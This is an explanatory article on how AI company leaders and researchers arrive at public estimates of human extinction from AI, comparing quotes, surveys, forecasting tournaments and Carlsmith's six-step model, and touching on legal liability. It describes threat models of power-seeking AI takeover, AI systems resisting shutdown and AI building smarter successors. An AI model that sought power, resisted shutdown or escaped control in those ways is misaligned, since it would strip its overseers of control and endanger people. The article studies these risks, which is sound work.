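# AI Executives' Public Estimates of Human Extinction: How the Numbers Are Made, What They Mean and Whether They Could Create Legal Liability

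## What AI company leaders have said about extinction

For more than a decade, people who run or work for AI companies have said in public that the technology might end humanity, and some have given a probability. The published estimates range from zero to more than 25% and come from chief executives, employees speaking for themselves, and scientists outside the companies. The speakers were answering different questions, and few defined the outcome they had in mind. These numbers circulated mostly among specialists until September 2026, when a resignation at one company brought them to a very large audience.

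On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, the maker of Claude. He had spent three years at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. He posted on X that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report.

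Coxon wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out, but he gave no probability of his own. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the line and the replies to it. Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate rather than fake, given the pressure it operates under. He also said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

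Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, answered within a day. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reproduces the full post, in which Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic is trying its best but does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

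Hubinger later wrote that "the risk from present models is low," a qualification that was less widely reported. Gaydio, a British radio station, carried the quote in a Sky News report. Hubinger worried that AI would use its own capabilities to build a smarter version of itself, and he thought this was happening faster than expected. His estimate, which covers ten years, therefore concerns systems that do not exist yet. Financial Express adds that the estimate was personal and that Anthropic had not officially assigned any such probability. Hubinger did not explain how the deaths would come about, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).

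### The terms

A number like Hubinger's is informally called p(doom), a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity. The catastrophe meant varies between speakers, and even within one news outlet. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* defines p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* uses "doom" for several dangers, including AI systems that resist being shut down and people who use AI to design biological weapons. The same person should therefore give a higher figure for the broad sense than for the narrow one. Both figures are credences, meaning probabilities that express someone's degree of belief, and neither is based on a measured rate of AI destroying civilisations.

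Extinction means the death of all humans, and existential catastrophe is a broader term. The website *Existential Risk* counts as existential both the extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Many writers would call it an existential catastrophe if people lived on for centuries under AI systems that they could never again control or switch off, even if nobody died as a result. Anyone who counts human extinction as an existential catastrophe must therefore give existential catastrophe at least as high a probability as human extinction over the same period.

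A superintelligence is an AI system, not yet built, that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as its developers or users intend, and it gets harder as systems take on tasks that their makers cannot fully follow. When Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, he meant that the company did not know how to make such a system reliably do what people want. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, which are companies that train the most capable AI models.

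### The record

Company leaders have made most of their statements about extinction in interviews or on stage, and much of what they said now circulates in second-hand collections. ControlAI, a campaign group, keeps a long list of these quotations, with dates, which is useful but needs checking.

ControlAI's entry for Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, quotes an interview he gave to the publication Less Wrong in 2011, a year after DeepMind's founding. According to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, the interviewer asked for the probability of negative consequences "as a result of badly done AI" and defined "negative" as human extinction. ControlAI's paraphrase of the question omits the words "badly done". Its quotation also leaves out Legg's next sentence, in which he said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. NZEDGE's article stops quoting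 him before he gives his numbers.

In 2015 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, was president of the startup investor Y Combinator, and he spoke about AI at a conference held by Airbnb. Weinberger (2015), in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm says we're in a 'mega-bubble'*, reported Altman's view that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. ControlAI dates the remark to July, but Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, quoted Weinberger's article on 6 June. TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world* gives a looser wording, "sort of lead to the end of the world", and describes the remark as a joke. Altman probably did deliver it as one, but in the same conversation he said that if he were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion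 to AI safety research. He had made the same point seriously in an essay a few months earlier. That essay predates OpenAI, as the introduction to *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* notes.

The later statements have shorter reporting histories. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his 25% estimate at an event hosted by Axios, and Axios' *Amodei on AI* first reported it. Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, spoke to Fortune in August 2026, and *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026) relays her answer. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke to CBS the following month, and the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy paraphrases him.

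The table lists company heads and founders first, by date, then other staff, and finally Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who speaks as an outside scientist.

| Speaker and role at the time | Date | Words | Question or occasion | Outcome meant | Time limit and conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | June 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Probability of extinction "as a result of badly done AI" | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI; assumes that the AI is badly done | ControlAI; NZEDGE |
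| Sam Altman, president of Y Combinator | February 2015 | "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | His own essay, on superhuman machine intelligence | End of humanity | None; no probability | ControlAI |
| Sam Altman, same role | By 6 June 2015 | "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" | On-stage interview, on the AI market | "End of the world", undefined | None; no figure | Weinberger |
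| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | January 2023 | "lights out for all of us" | Description of "the bad case" | Apparently extinction | None; no probability | ControlAI |
| Sam Altman, same role | October 2025 | "Yes" | Whether superintelligence is still the greatest threat to mankind's existence | End of mankind | None; no probability | ControlAI |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | October 2023 | "somewhere between 10 per cent and 25 per cent" | His chance of a very bad result; exact question not in the list | Something "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | None | ControlAI |
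| Dario Amodei, same role | September 2025 | "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" | His p(doom) | Undefined | None | Axios |
| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | October 2023 | "as seriously as other major global challenges, like climate change" | How to treat the risks of AI | AI risks in general | None; no probability | ControlAI |
| Elon Musk, chief executive of xAI, Tesla and SpaceX | February 2025 | "only 20% chance of annihilation" | Not in the list | Annihilation | None | ControlAI |
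| Elon Musk, same role | March 2025 | "20% likely, maybe 10%" | Senator Cruz: how real is the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity? | Annihilation of humanity | "5 to 10 years" | ControlAI |
| Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google | June 2025 | "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | Lex Fridman's podcast, on p(doom) | Undefined | None; expects humanity to respond if the risk is high | Axios; ControlAI |
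| Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia | September 2026 | 0% (paraphrase) | CBS interview | Human extinction | By 2030 | Attack of the Fanboy |
| Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer, Google DeepMind | August 2026 | "not zero"; estimates are "just guessing" | Whether AI could cause human extinction | Human extinction | None; declined to give a figure | Basir |
| Evan Hubinger, Alignment Science lead, Anthropic | September 2026 | ">10% within the next decade" | Reply to Coxon's post | Death of all humans | Ten years | CBS News |
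| Geoffrey Hinton, outside scientist | June 2024 | "more than 50%" | Not in the list | "Existential threat" | None | ControlAI |
| Geoffrey Hinton, same | Reported August 2026 | 10–20% (paraphrase) | Not in the report | Human extinction | 30 years | Basir |

Amodei's 25% is the figure readers are most likely to misread as a probability of extinction. When Jim VandeHei of Axios asked for his p(doom), he said "I really hate that term", then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". These add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mediocre future and suggests that he was speaking loosely. If extinction is one of the ways things could go really badly, his probability of extinction is at most 25%, but he gave no minimum. Hubinger, a researcher at Amodei's company, put the probability that all humans die at "more than 10%", so he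 could be more pessimistic about extinction than Amodei even though his number is lower.

Journalists have reported estimates of catastrophe as estimates of extinction. In 2023, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, which could include a collapse that most people survive. Axios cited the same range but wrote that the makers of AI see "a 1 in 10, maybe 1 in 5, chance it wipes away our species". Amodei may well believe that too, but he had not said it.

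Different time limits make the estimates just as hard to compare. Huang's zero covers only the period to 2030, the date in Coxon's post, while Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. Both numbers could be right if all the danger falls in the last six years, though Huang's broader view still conflicts with Hubinger's, since Huang also called the most apocalyptic predictions unsupported by science. Hinton's 10–20% covers thirty years. At a constant rate, that is roughly 3–7% per decade, which is below Hubinger's minimum, although the thirty-year figure looks at least as high as Hubinger's.

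Musk's answers are hard to reconcile. In February 2025 he gave "only" a 20% chance of annihilation, with no end date, and presented the figure as reassuring because it left an 80% chance of a good outcome. A month later he told Senator Ted Cruz 20%, or maybe 10%, for the next five to ten years. A shorter period should carry a lower probability unless nearly all of the risk lies within it. Musk may think it does, but more likely 20% is a round number he tends to give.

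Some of the statements are conditional, and people tend to omit the condition when they repeat them. Legg's range assumed that somebody builds the AI badly. To get an overall probability of extinction, one has to multiply his range by the chance that this happens, then add whatever risk remains if the AI is built well. With a 50% chance of that bad work and no risk otherwise, his 5–50% becomes 2.5–25%. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in the week of Coxon's resignation, also spoke conditionally. If people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he wrote in a statement that Axios quoted, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". His statement doesn't estimate how likely people are to build it that way, and it refers to the deaths of most people rather than everyone.

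Pichai thinks the probability of catastrophe depends partly on what people believe about it. He told Fridman that if p(doom) were high, all of humanity would at some point unite to prevent the catastrophe, so he was optimistic even though the underlying risk was "pretty high". Depending on which part of this answer is quoted, he can sound like an optimist or close to Hinton. He gave no number for the risk, either before or after this collective effort.

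The speaker's position matters as well as the wording. Altman headed an AI company when he spoke in 2023 and 2025, but not when he made his bluntest statement in 2015, so that statement was not a frontier developer's description of its own product. Nvidia differs from the AI developers because its main business is selling the chips on which others train their models. Hubinger is an employee who leads a research team, but Stanciuc calls him a "serving executive", which makes his post sound more official than it was. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that may outdo their supervisors), gave no figure. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which is a wider category than Hubinger's.

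According to Axios, Marks wrote that concern generally rises with seniority, and Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Neither named anyone, so outsiders cannot check their claims. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works at none of these companies, said in 2024 that the companies think there is "maybe a 5 or 10% chance" of losing control and facing extinction. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said in 2023 that he had met nobody in the AI laboratories who put the risk below 1%. ControlAI lists both remarks, which are hearsay about unnamed people.

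Hinton is the only clear case of a speaker admitting that he held back his number. In June 2024 he said that he actually put the existential threat above 50%, but "I don't say that because there's other people think it's less". His motive was deference to other people's judgement rather than public relations. His private estimate was more than 2.5 times the top of the 10–20% range that the press usually quotes for him, so a speaker's public estimate can be well below his private one. It is impossible to tell from interviews how common this is. Surveys of experts, in which many people answer the same question, provide somewhat better evidence.

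### The statement of May 2023

AI company leaders have come closest to a joint position in a one-sentence statement that includes no numerical estimate. The Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, published it for signature in May 2023. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", like the work against other dangers to whole societies, including pandemics and nuclear war. They included Altman, Hassabis, Ibrahim, Bill Gates and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Basir notes that leaders of Anthropic also signed.

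The sentence is more precise than the interviews because it refers only to extinction. It doesn't include a time limit or explain how extinction would happen. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could sincerely sign it, since a small chance of losing everyone may well deserve priority, and so could someone who puts it at one in two. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war concerns how much attention AI should get and leaves open whether the three dangers are equally likely.

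The statement also commits its signatories to rather little. A "global priority" is a task for governments and the world at large, and nothing in the sentence obliges a company to slow down, publish its own estimate or say whether its own models are part of the danger. That helps to explain how the heads of competing companies could all sign it. The signatures do show that by May 2023 these people were willing to say in public that extinction from AI was a risk worth acting on, and Ibrahim's "not zero" of August 2026 goes no further than that.

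### Where the law comes in

Readers need three legal terms to see why the wording matters outside the argument about AI. Negligence is harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care owed to them. Recklessness is consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something.

A public statement about extinction can come before a court in three ways. The first is that making the statement may itself break the law, as a threat of violence can. In that case, the speaker's sincerity and how listeners would understand the words matter much more than the percentage given.

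An executive's public statement about extinction risk can also be a misleading or inadequate warning. The complaint is then that what the company knew differed from what it told the people who relied on it, such as customers, regulators or the investors who read Anthropic's share prospectus. Coxon's claim that executives soften their language for the press would matter a good deal to such a complaint if anyone could prove it.

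A statement can also be evidence about other conduct, where the alleged wrong is building or releasing a dangerous system. The plaintiff then uses the statement to show what the company knew when it went ahead, as in a November 2026 lawsuit. Right after giving his estimate of more than 10%, Hubinger admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet to align superintelligence. That admission may be more useful to such a plaintiff than the estimate, because it describes the present state of his own team's work rather than an opinion about the future.

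## How a probability of extinction is arrived at

Every estimate that company leaders have given of the probability of extinction by AI is a credence, or degree of belief. An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting houses and past fires, but extinction by AI has never happened, so there are no past cases to count. Someone with a credence of 10% in extinction should consider it about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten.

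People trust weather forecasters because it rains on about a tenth of the days to which they give a 10% chance, and a year of forecasts is enough to check this. An extinction forecast concerns a single event, so it can't be tested this way. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will not refute a 10% estimate for the decade, because the estimate gave survival a 90% chance. Outsiders can check only whether a speaker's numbers are consistent with one another and how the speaker got them.

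### Answers on the spot

Most of the well-known figures are replies to an interviewer. In 2023, an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, how likely she was to die from AI before 2100. She answered, "off the top of my head, I would say like 20 percent or something". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects this reply and others like it. Jan Leike's interviewer offered his own guess first, "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent", and Leike, then co-lead of an alignment team at OpenAI, said that he would probably give that range too.

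Krakovna and Leike presumably drew on years of relevant work for their quick answers, but nobody else can trace how that work led to their numbers. Leike's range also shows how easily people accept a suggested figure. There is no way to tell whether he would have agreed just as readily to 5–80%.

### Multiplying the steps

A more open method is to list the things that must all happen before the catastrophe, estimate each and multiply. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave the best-known example while he was working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He asked how likely it was that AI systems seeking power against their makers' intentions would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His argument has six steps, and each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have come true:

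P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

The table shows Carlsmith's inputs beside an illustrative set, not his own, that is moderately more pessimistic at five of the six steps.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Running product | Raised input | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
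| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 60% | 43.2% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 80% | 34.6% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 60% | 20.7% |
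| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% | 19.7% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's inputs gives about 5%. The raised inputs give about 20%, nearly four times as much, although no single input rose by more than 20 percentage points. Two people who accept the same argument but differ a little at each step can therefore reach totals that make them seem to disagree fundamentally.

When Carlsmith put in low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his total had risen to more than 10%. The note doesn't give new values for the steps, so readers can't tell which ones he revised.

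Carlsmith also describes three ways in which multiplying probabilities can mislead. First, people find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have happened. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, safety work has gone badly, so the estimate for step 5 should be higher than it seems from today. Forgetting this makes the product too low. Second, few people are willing to assign a probability as high as 99%, so splitting an argument into more steps can lower the product too far. Ten steps at 90% each come to only 35%. Third, catastrophe might arrive by a path that skips one of the steps, so the product is a minimum. He would add a percentage point or two for such paths.

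Combining the steps can cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high, because a single broad question makes it easy to overlook how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith tried three steps (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%. He doubted that this was much of a test, because by then he was used to thinking in six steps.

The list of steps is probably more useful than the final probability. Someone who thinks 5% is absurd can point to the step they think is wrong, because Carlsmith explains each one. For instance, he put step 3 at only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to expose many unsafe systems before release. Step 5 requires that humans permanently lose power, which could happen without their dying out, so his total is not an estimate of extinction.

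### Splitting the outcomes

In 2023, Paul Christiano instead divided the bad futures by type. He wrote down his figures after seeing people misinterpret numbers he had quoted on a podcast. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out those written figures.

He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. Of this, 15 points were for takeover by systems that humans build, and 7 were for cases in which those systems do not take over but build smarter ones that do. He gave a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of the creation of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 of those points. The other 9 were for deaths by other means, such as a more destructive war during a period of very rapid change.

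His largest number, 46%, was the probability that humanity would have "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. It is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other permanent failures, such as a lasting dystopia or a civilisation that drives itself mad.

These figures overlap, so adding 20% to 46% would count some outcomes twice. None of them is a probability of extinction. By "most humans" Christiano meant more than half, which leaves up to four billion survivors. A journalist who wanted "Christiano's p(doom)" could defend 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* reports his earlier spoken estimate, a 10–20% chance of a takeover with "many" or "most" humans dead, but the headline gives only the top of that range.

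Christiano warned readers not to rely on these numbers. He wrote that only the 15% had much to do with his work, and that he wouldn't recommend deferring even to that. The numbers are also old. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as now seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". That sounds worse than his 2023 view, but he attached no percentage to it.

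### Moving towards other people's views

Geoffrey Hinton's private estimate is above 50%, and his public estimate is 10–20% because it allows for other people's lower estimates. It is sensible to give their estimates some weight, because when equally informed people disagree, the average of their guesses is usually closer to the truth than a typical guess.

The result depends heavily on how much weight Hinton gives his own view. Suppose, for illustration, that his own figure is 50% and that he takes everyone else to be at 5%. A weighted average of the two is between 10% and 20% if he gives his own view between a ninth and a third of the weight, and 27.5% if he weights them equally. But many forecasters average odds instead of probabilities. With equal weights, the geometric mean of odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 19 is about 1 to 4.4, which is a probability of 19%. Hinton has not said how he combined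 the two views.

Adjusting estimates for other people's views can also make them converge without anyone having learned anything. This happens if Hinton moves his figure towards his colleagues' and they then move theirs towards his. The talk *Will AI end everything?* advises listeners to make their own guess before taking anyone else's into account. It would help if speakers said whether the figure they were giving was their own guess or an adjusted one.

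He gave a third answer in September 2026. He told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", though he also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He was judging a figure already in the news, so this is weak evidence that he would have reached it unprompted.

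### Surveys of AI researchers

Elicitation is a fixed procedure for getting people to state their beliefs as numbers. The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known survey of this kind four times since 2016. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group wrote to about 20,000 researchers, paid those who took part, and did not mention risk in the invitation. About 15% replied.

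The survey's main question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent received one of three versions at random. The median answer was 5% for the general version, 5% for a version limited to the next hundred years, and 10% for a version that asked only about humans failing to control advanced AI. The third figure should not be higher than the first, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

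AI Impacts published the next wave of its survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. The figures here come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. On the general question, the median had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

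Critics doubt that the respondents are typical of AI researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined the 2023 invitation after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were written "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many other sceptics also declined, the medians are too high. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, raises the opposite worry, that surveys of AI researchers over-represent people who are optimistic about AI's potential.

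AI Impacts has a good reply to Dietterich. Among the 2023 respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was also 5%, so activists can't have produced the result. But this also means that people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else, which makes 5% look more like a polite way to say "unlikely but possible" than the outcome of any analysis. AI Impacts calls the answers rough estimates but argues that they are still useful because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

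The choice of respondents can change the figure a lot. When the organisers of a meeting on existential risk surveyed 59 attendees in February 2026, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The AI Impacts survey is also a poor guide to the views of company staff. Portfolio notes that frontier developers publish less and less in the venues from which the survey draws its names, so their researchers are probably under-represented.

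Agreement between sources isn't always independent support. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, five times each. The 10% figure matches the researchers' latest median, but the models learned from text in which people discuss such numbers, so they are most likely repeating what they learned.

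### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict, tried to improve on one-off answers by having people debate their forecasts in a 2022 tournament. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters completed four stages of forecasting and debate from June to October. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about events a few months or years away. The institute rewarded participants for accuracy and for persuading one another.

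The experts' median for extinction caused by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, about an eighth of that. Months of debate, running to millions of words, did not bring the two groups' forecasts together. Individual forecasts also varied enormously, which the medians don't show. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* compares the forecasts for several kinds of extinction risk and leaves out people who answered zero. Even without those answers, a forecast near the top of the range was thousands of times as high as one near the bottom. The usual ways of averaging the forecasts gave results that differed by a factor of at least 12, and by a factor of 179 for one risk.

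The institute later looked for the source of the disagreement by bringing together 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical, and asking them to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group moved much. The participants expected one of the best cruxes they found to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Over the next thousand years, however, the concerned group gave a 40% probability to AI doing humanity severe harm of some kind, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how fast things happen and how well societies adapt. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses these cruxes and worldviews in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what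 superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

By 2025 some of the tournament's short-range questions had been settled. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to a set of AI advances that later happened, and experts had given 24.6%, according to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more. This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% only because they have better records, but it doesn't show that the experts' 3% is right. A list of advances that all happened favours whoever expected more progress, and someone can be right about AI test scores but wrong about what capable systems will do to people.

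The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's survey of May and June 2026, which asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes more than 10% of the people alive to die within five years. The median expert gives this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. Anyone who wants a single number also has to estimate how likely rapid progress is. If the chance of rapid progress is one in four, and progress is otherwise slow, the two forecasts combine to about 4%. If it is three in four, they combine to about 8%.

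The table sets these results side by side. All figures are medians.

| Exercise | Who answered | Outcome | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 (published 2026) | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Experts | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
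| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Panel, 2026, slow progress | Experts | AI causes over 10% of people to die | 2100 | 2% |
| Panel, 2026, rapid progress | Experts | AI causes over 10% of people to die | 2100 | 10% |
| Panel, 2026 | Experts | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |

The last row shows how much the estimates depend on the threshold. An MIT study set a fairly low one, counting a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the study's 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause such a catastrophe by 2030. A headline about "catastrophe" could draw on that study or on the tournament, though they measure quite different things.

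### Percentages or odds

In a side experiment with the public, the institute asked 912 college graduates for percentages. Their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, it asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" and gave them ten examples for scale, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

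The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI to 1 in 30 million. The AI estimate had been 2%, or 1 in 50, so it fell by a factor of 600,000. No argument about AI that these people could have heard between the two surveys would explain so large a change.

The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which one caused the difference. A box marked "%" may have encouraged whole numbers between 1 and 99, or the examples of lightning and the presidency may have pulled the answers down. Either way, most of these respondents had no settled belief to report. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought that experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed, because most experts had already considered the topic and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That is plausible, but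 the tournament didn't test it. Even a much weaker effect would matter, because a tenfold drop would turn the experts' 3% into 0.3%, close to the superforecasters' answer.

### Conditions, time limits and rounding

An estimate of extinction risk can depend heavily on the conditions attached to it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two recent estimates that look similar. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50%, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams expects regulation or a slowdown, his overall estimate could be well below Irving's.

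Christiano is one of the few people who have given estimates both with and without such a condition. He put the probability of takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15% overall, but at about 50% if nobody makes any effort to prevent it. He admitted that "no effort" is hard to define, since a company that fixes a fault to please its customers is already making some effort.

For this reason, the page on the Yudkowsky and Soares website objects to single numbers altogether. One person may give a high figure because they think the world can't prevent the disaster, and another because they think it could but won't. Listeners who mistake the second view for the first may give up on a problem they could have solved. The objection is sound, but giving two numbers, as Christiano does, answers it better than giving none.

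Survey organizers can also misdescribe their question when they announce the results. The institute once presented a result from its panel as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would later say that the world looked most like the "rapid" scenario. The institute corrected its wording after a critic pointed this out, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*.

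Estimates that cover different periods must be converted to the same period before they can be compared. If the risk per decade is a constant *p*, the risk over *n* decades is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Hubinger's minimum of 10% for one decade would then become about 54% by 2100. The tournament experts' 3% by 2100 comes to roughly 0.4% per decade, about a twenty-fifth of Hubinger's minimum. The real risk is unlikely to be constant. It should be low until somebody builds a system capable of taking over, high for a while afterwards, and lower again if people survive that period and solve the problem. Christiano allowed for this by counting his ten years from the arrival of powerful AI.

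Almost everybody answers in round numbers. Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", and said that he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Rounding can also exaggerate changes in a survey. The AI Impacts median doubled from 5% to 10%, but concern rose by much less than that suggests. Answers cluster on those two values, and only 51% of respondents in the new wave gave 10% or more. If two or three in a hundred respondents had chosen 5% instead, the median would probably have stayed near 5%. In the 2023 wave, the share giving at least 10% was already between 38% and 51%, depending on the question.

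### Whether any executive has shown the working

No chief executive of an AI company appears to have published a derivation of his figure. *AI p(doom) Debate Ranges From Superintelligence to Human Extinction* (Crouse, 2025) repeats Amodei's and Musk's figures without showing how they were reached, and the interviews in which the two men gave them don't include those steps either. Amodei later distinguished between a really bad future and a really good one, but didn't divide either into more specific outcomes. A company's internal papers may contain a derivation that outsiders can't see.

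Some people at these companies know the method. Carlsmith thanks Hubinger and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, for input on earlier stages of his report. An executive could fill in the same six lines in an afternoon, and would then have to say publicly how likely he thinks it is that companies will deploy unsafe systems because the systems look attractive. For now, a critic who thinks Amodei's 25% is too high or too low has no particular step to dispute.

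## The view that the numbers are honest warnings

People who defend the executives' numbers as honest warnings mostly accept that the numbers are guesses. They argue that someone who works close to a danger has a duty to tell the public about it frankly, including roughly how likely he thinks the harm is, even if he can't show how he arrived at the figure.

### The duty to speak

This duty of candour rests on unequal knowledge. Employees of a frontier developer can see unreleased models and internal test results, and they know what worries their colleagues. The people who would die in a catastrophe know none of this, so they can't object or prepare unless somebody tells them. On this view, if executives sound calmer in the press than in private, as Coxon complains they do, they are failing in that duty.

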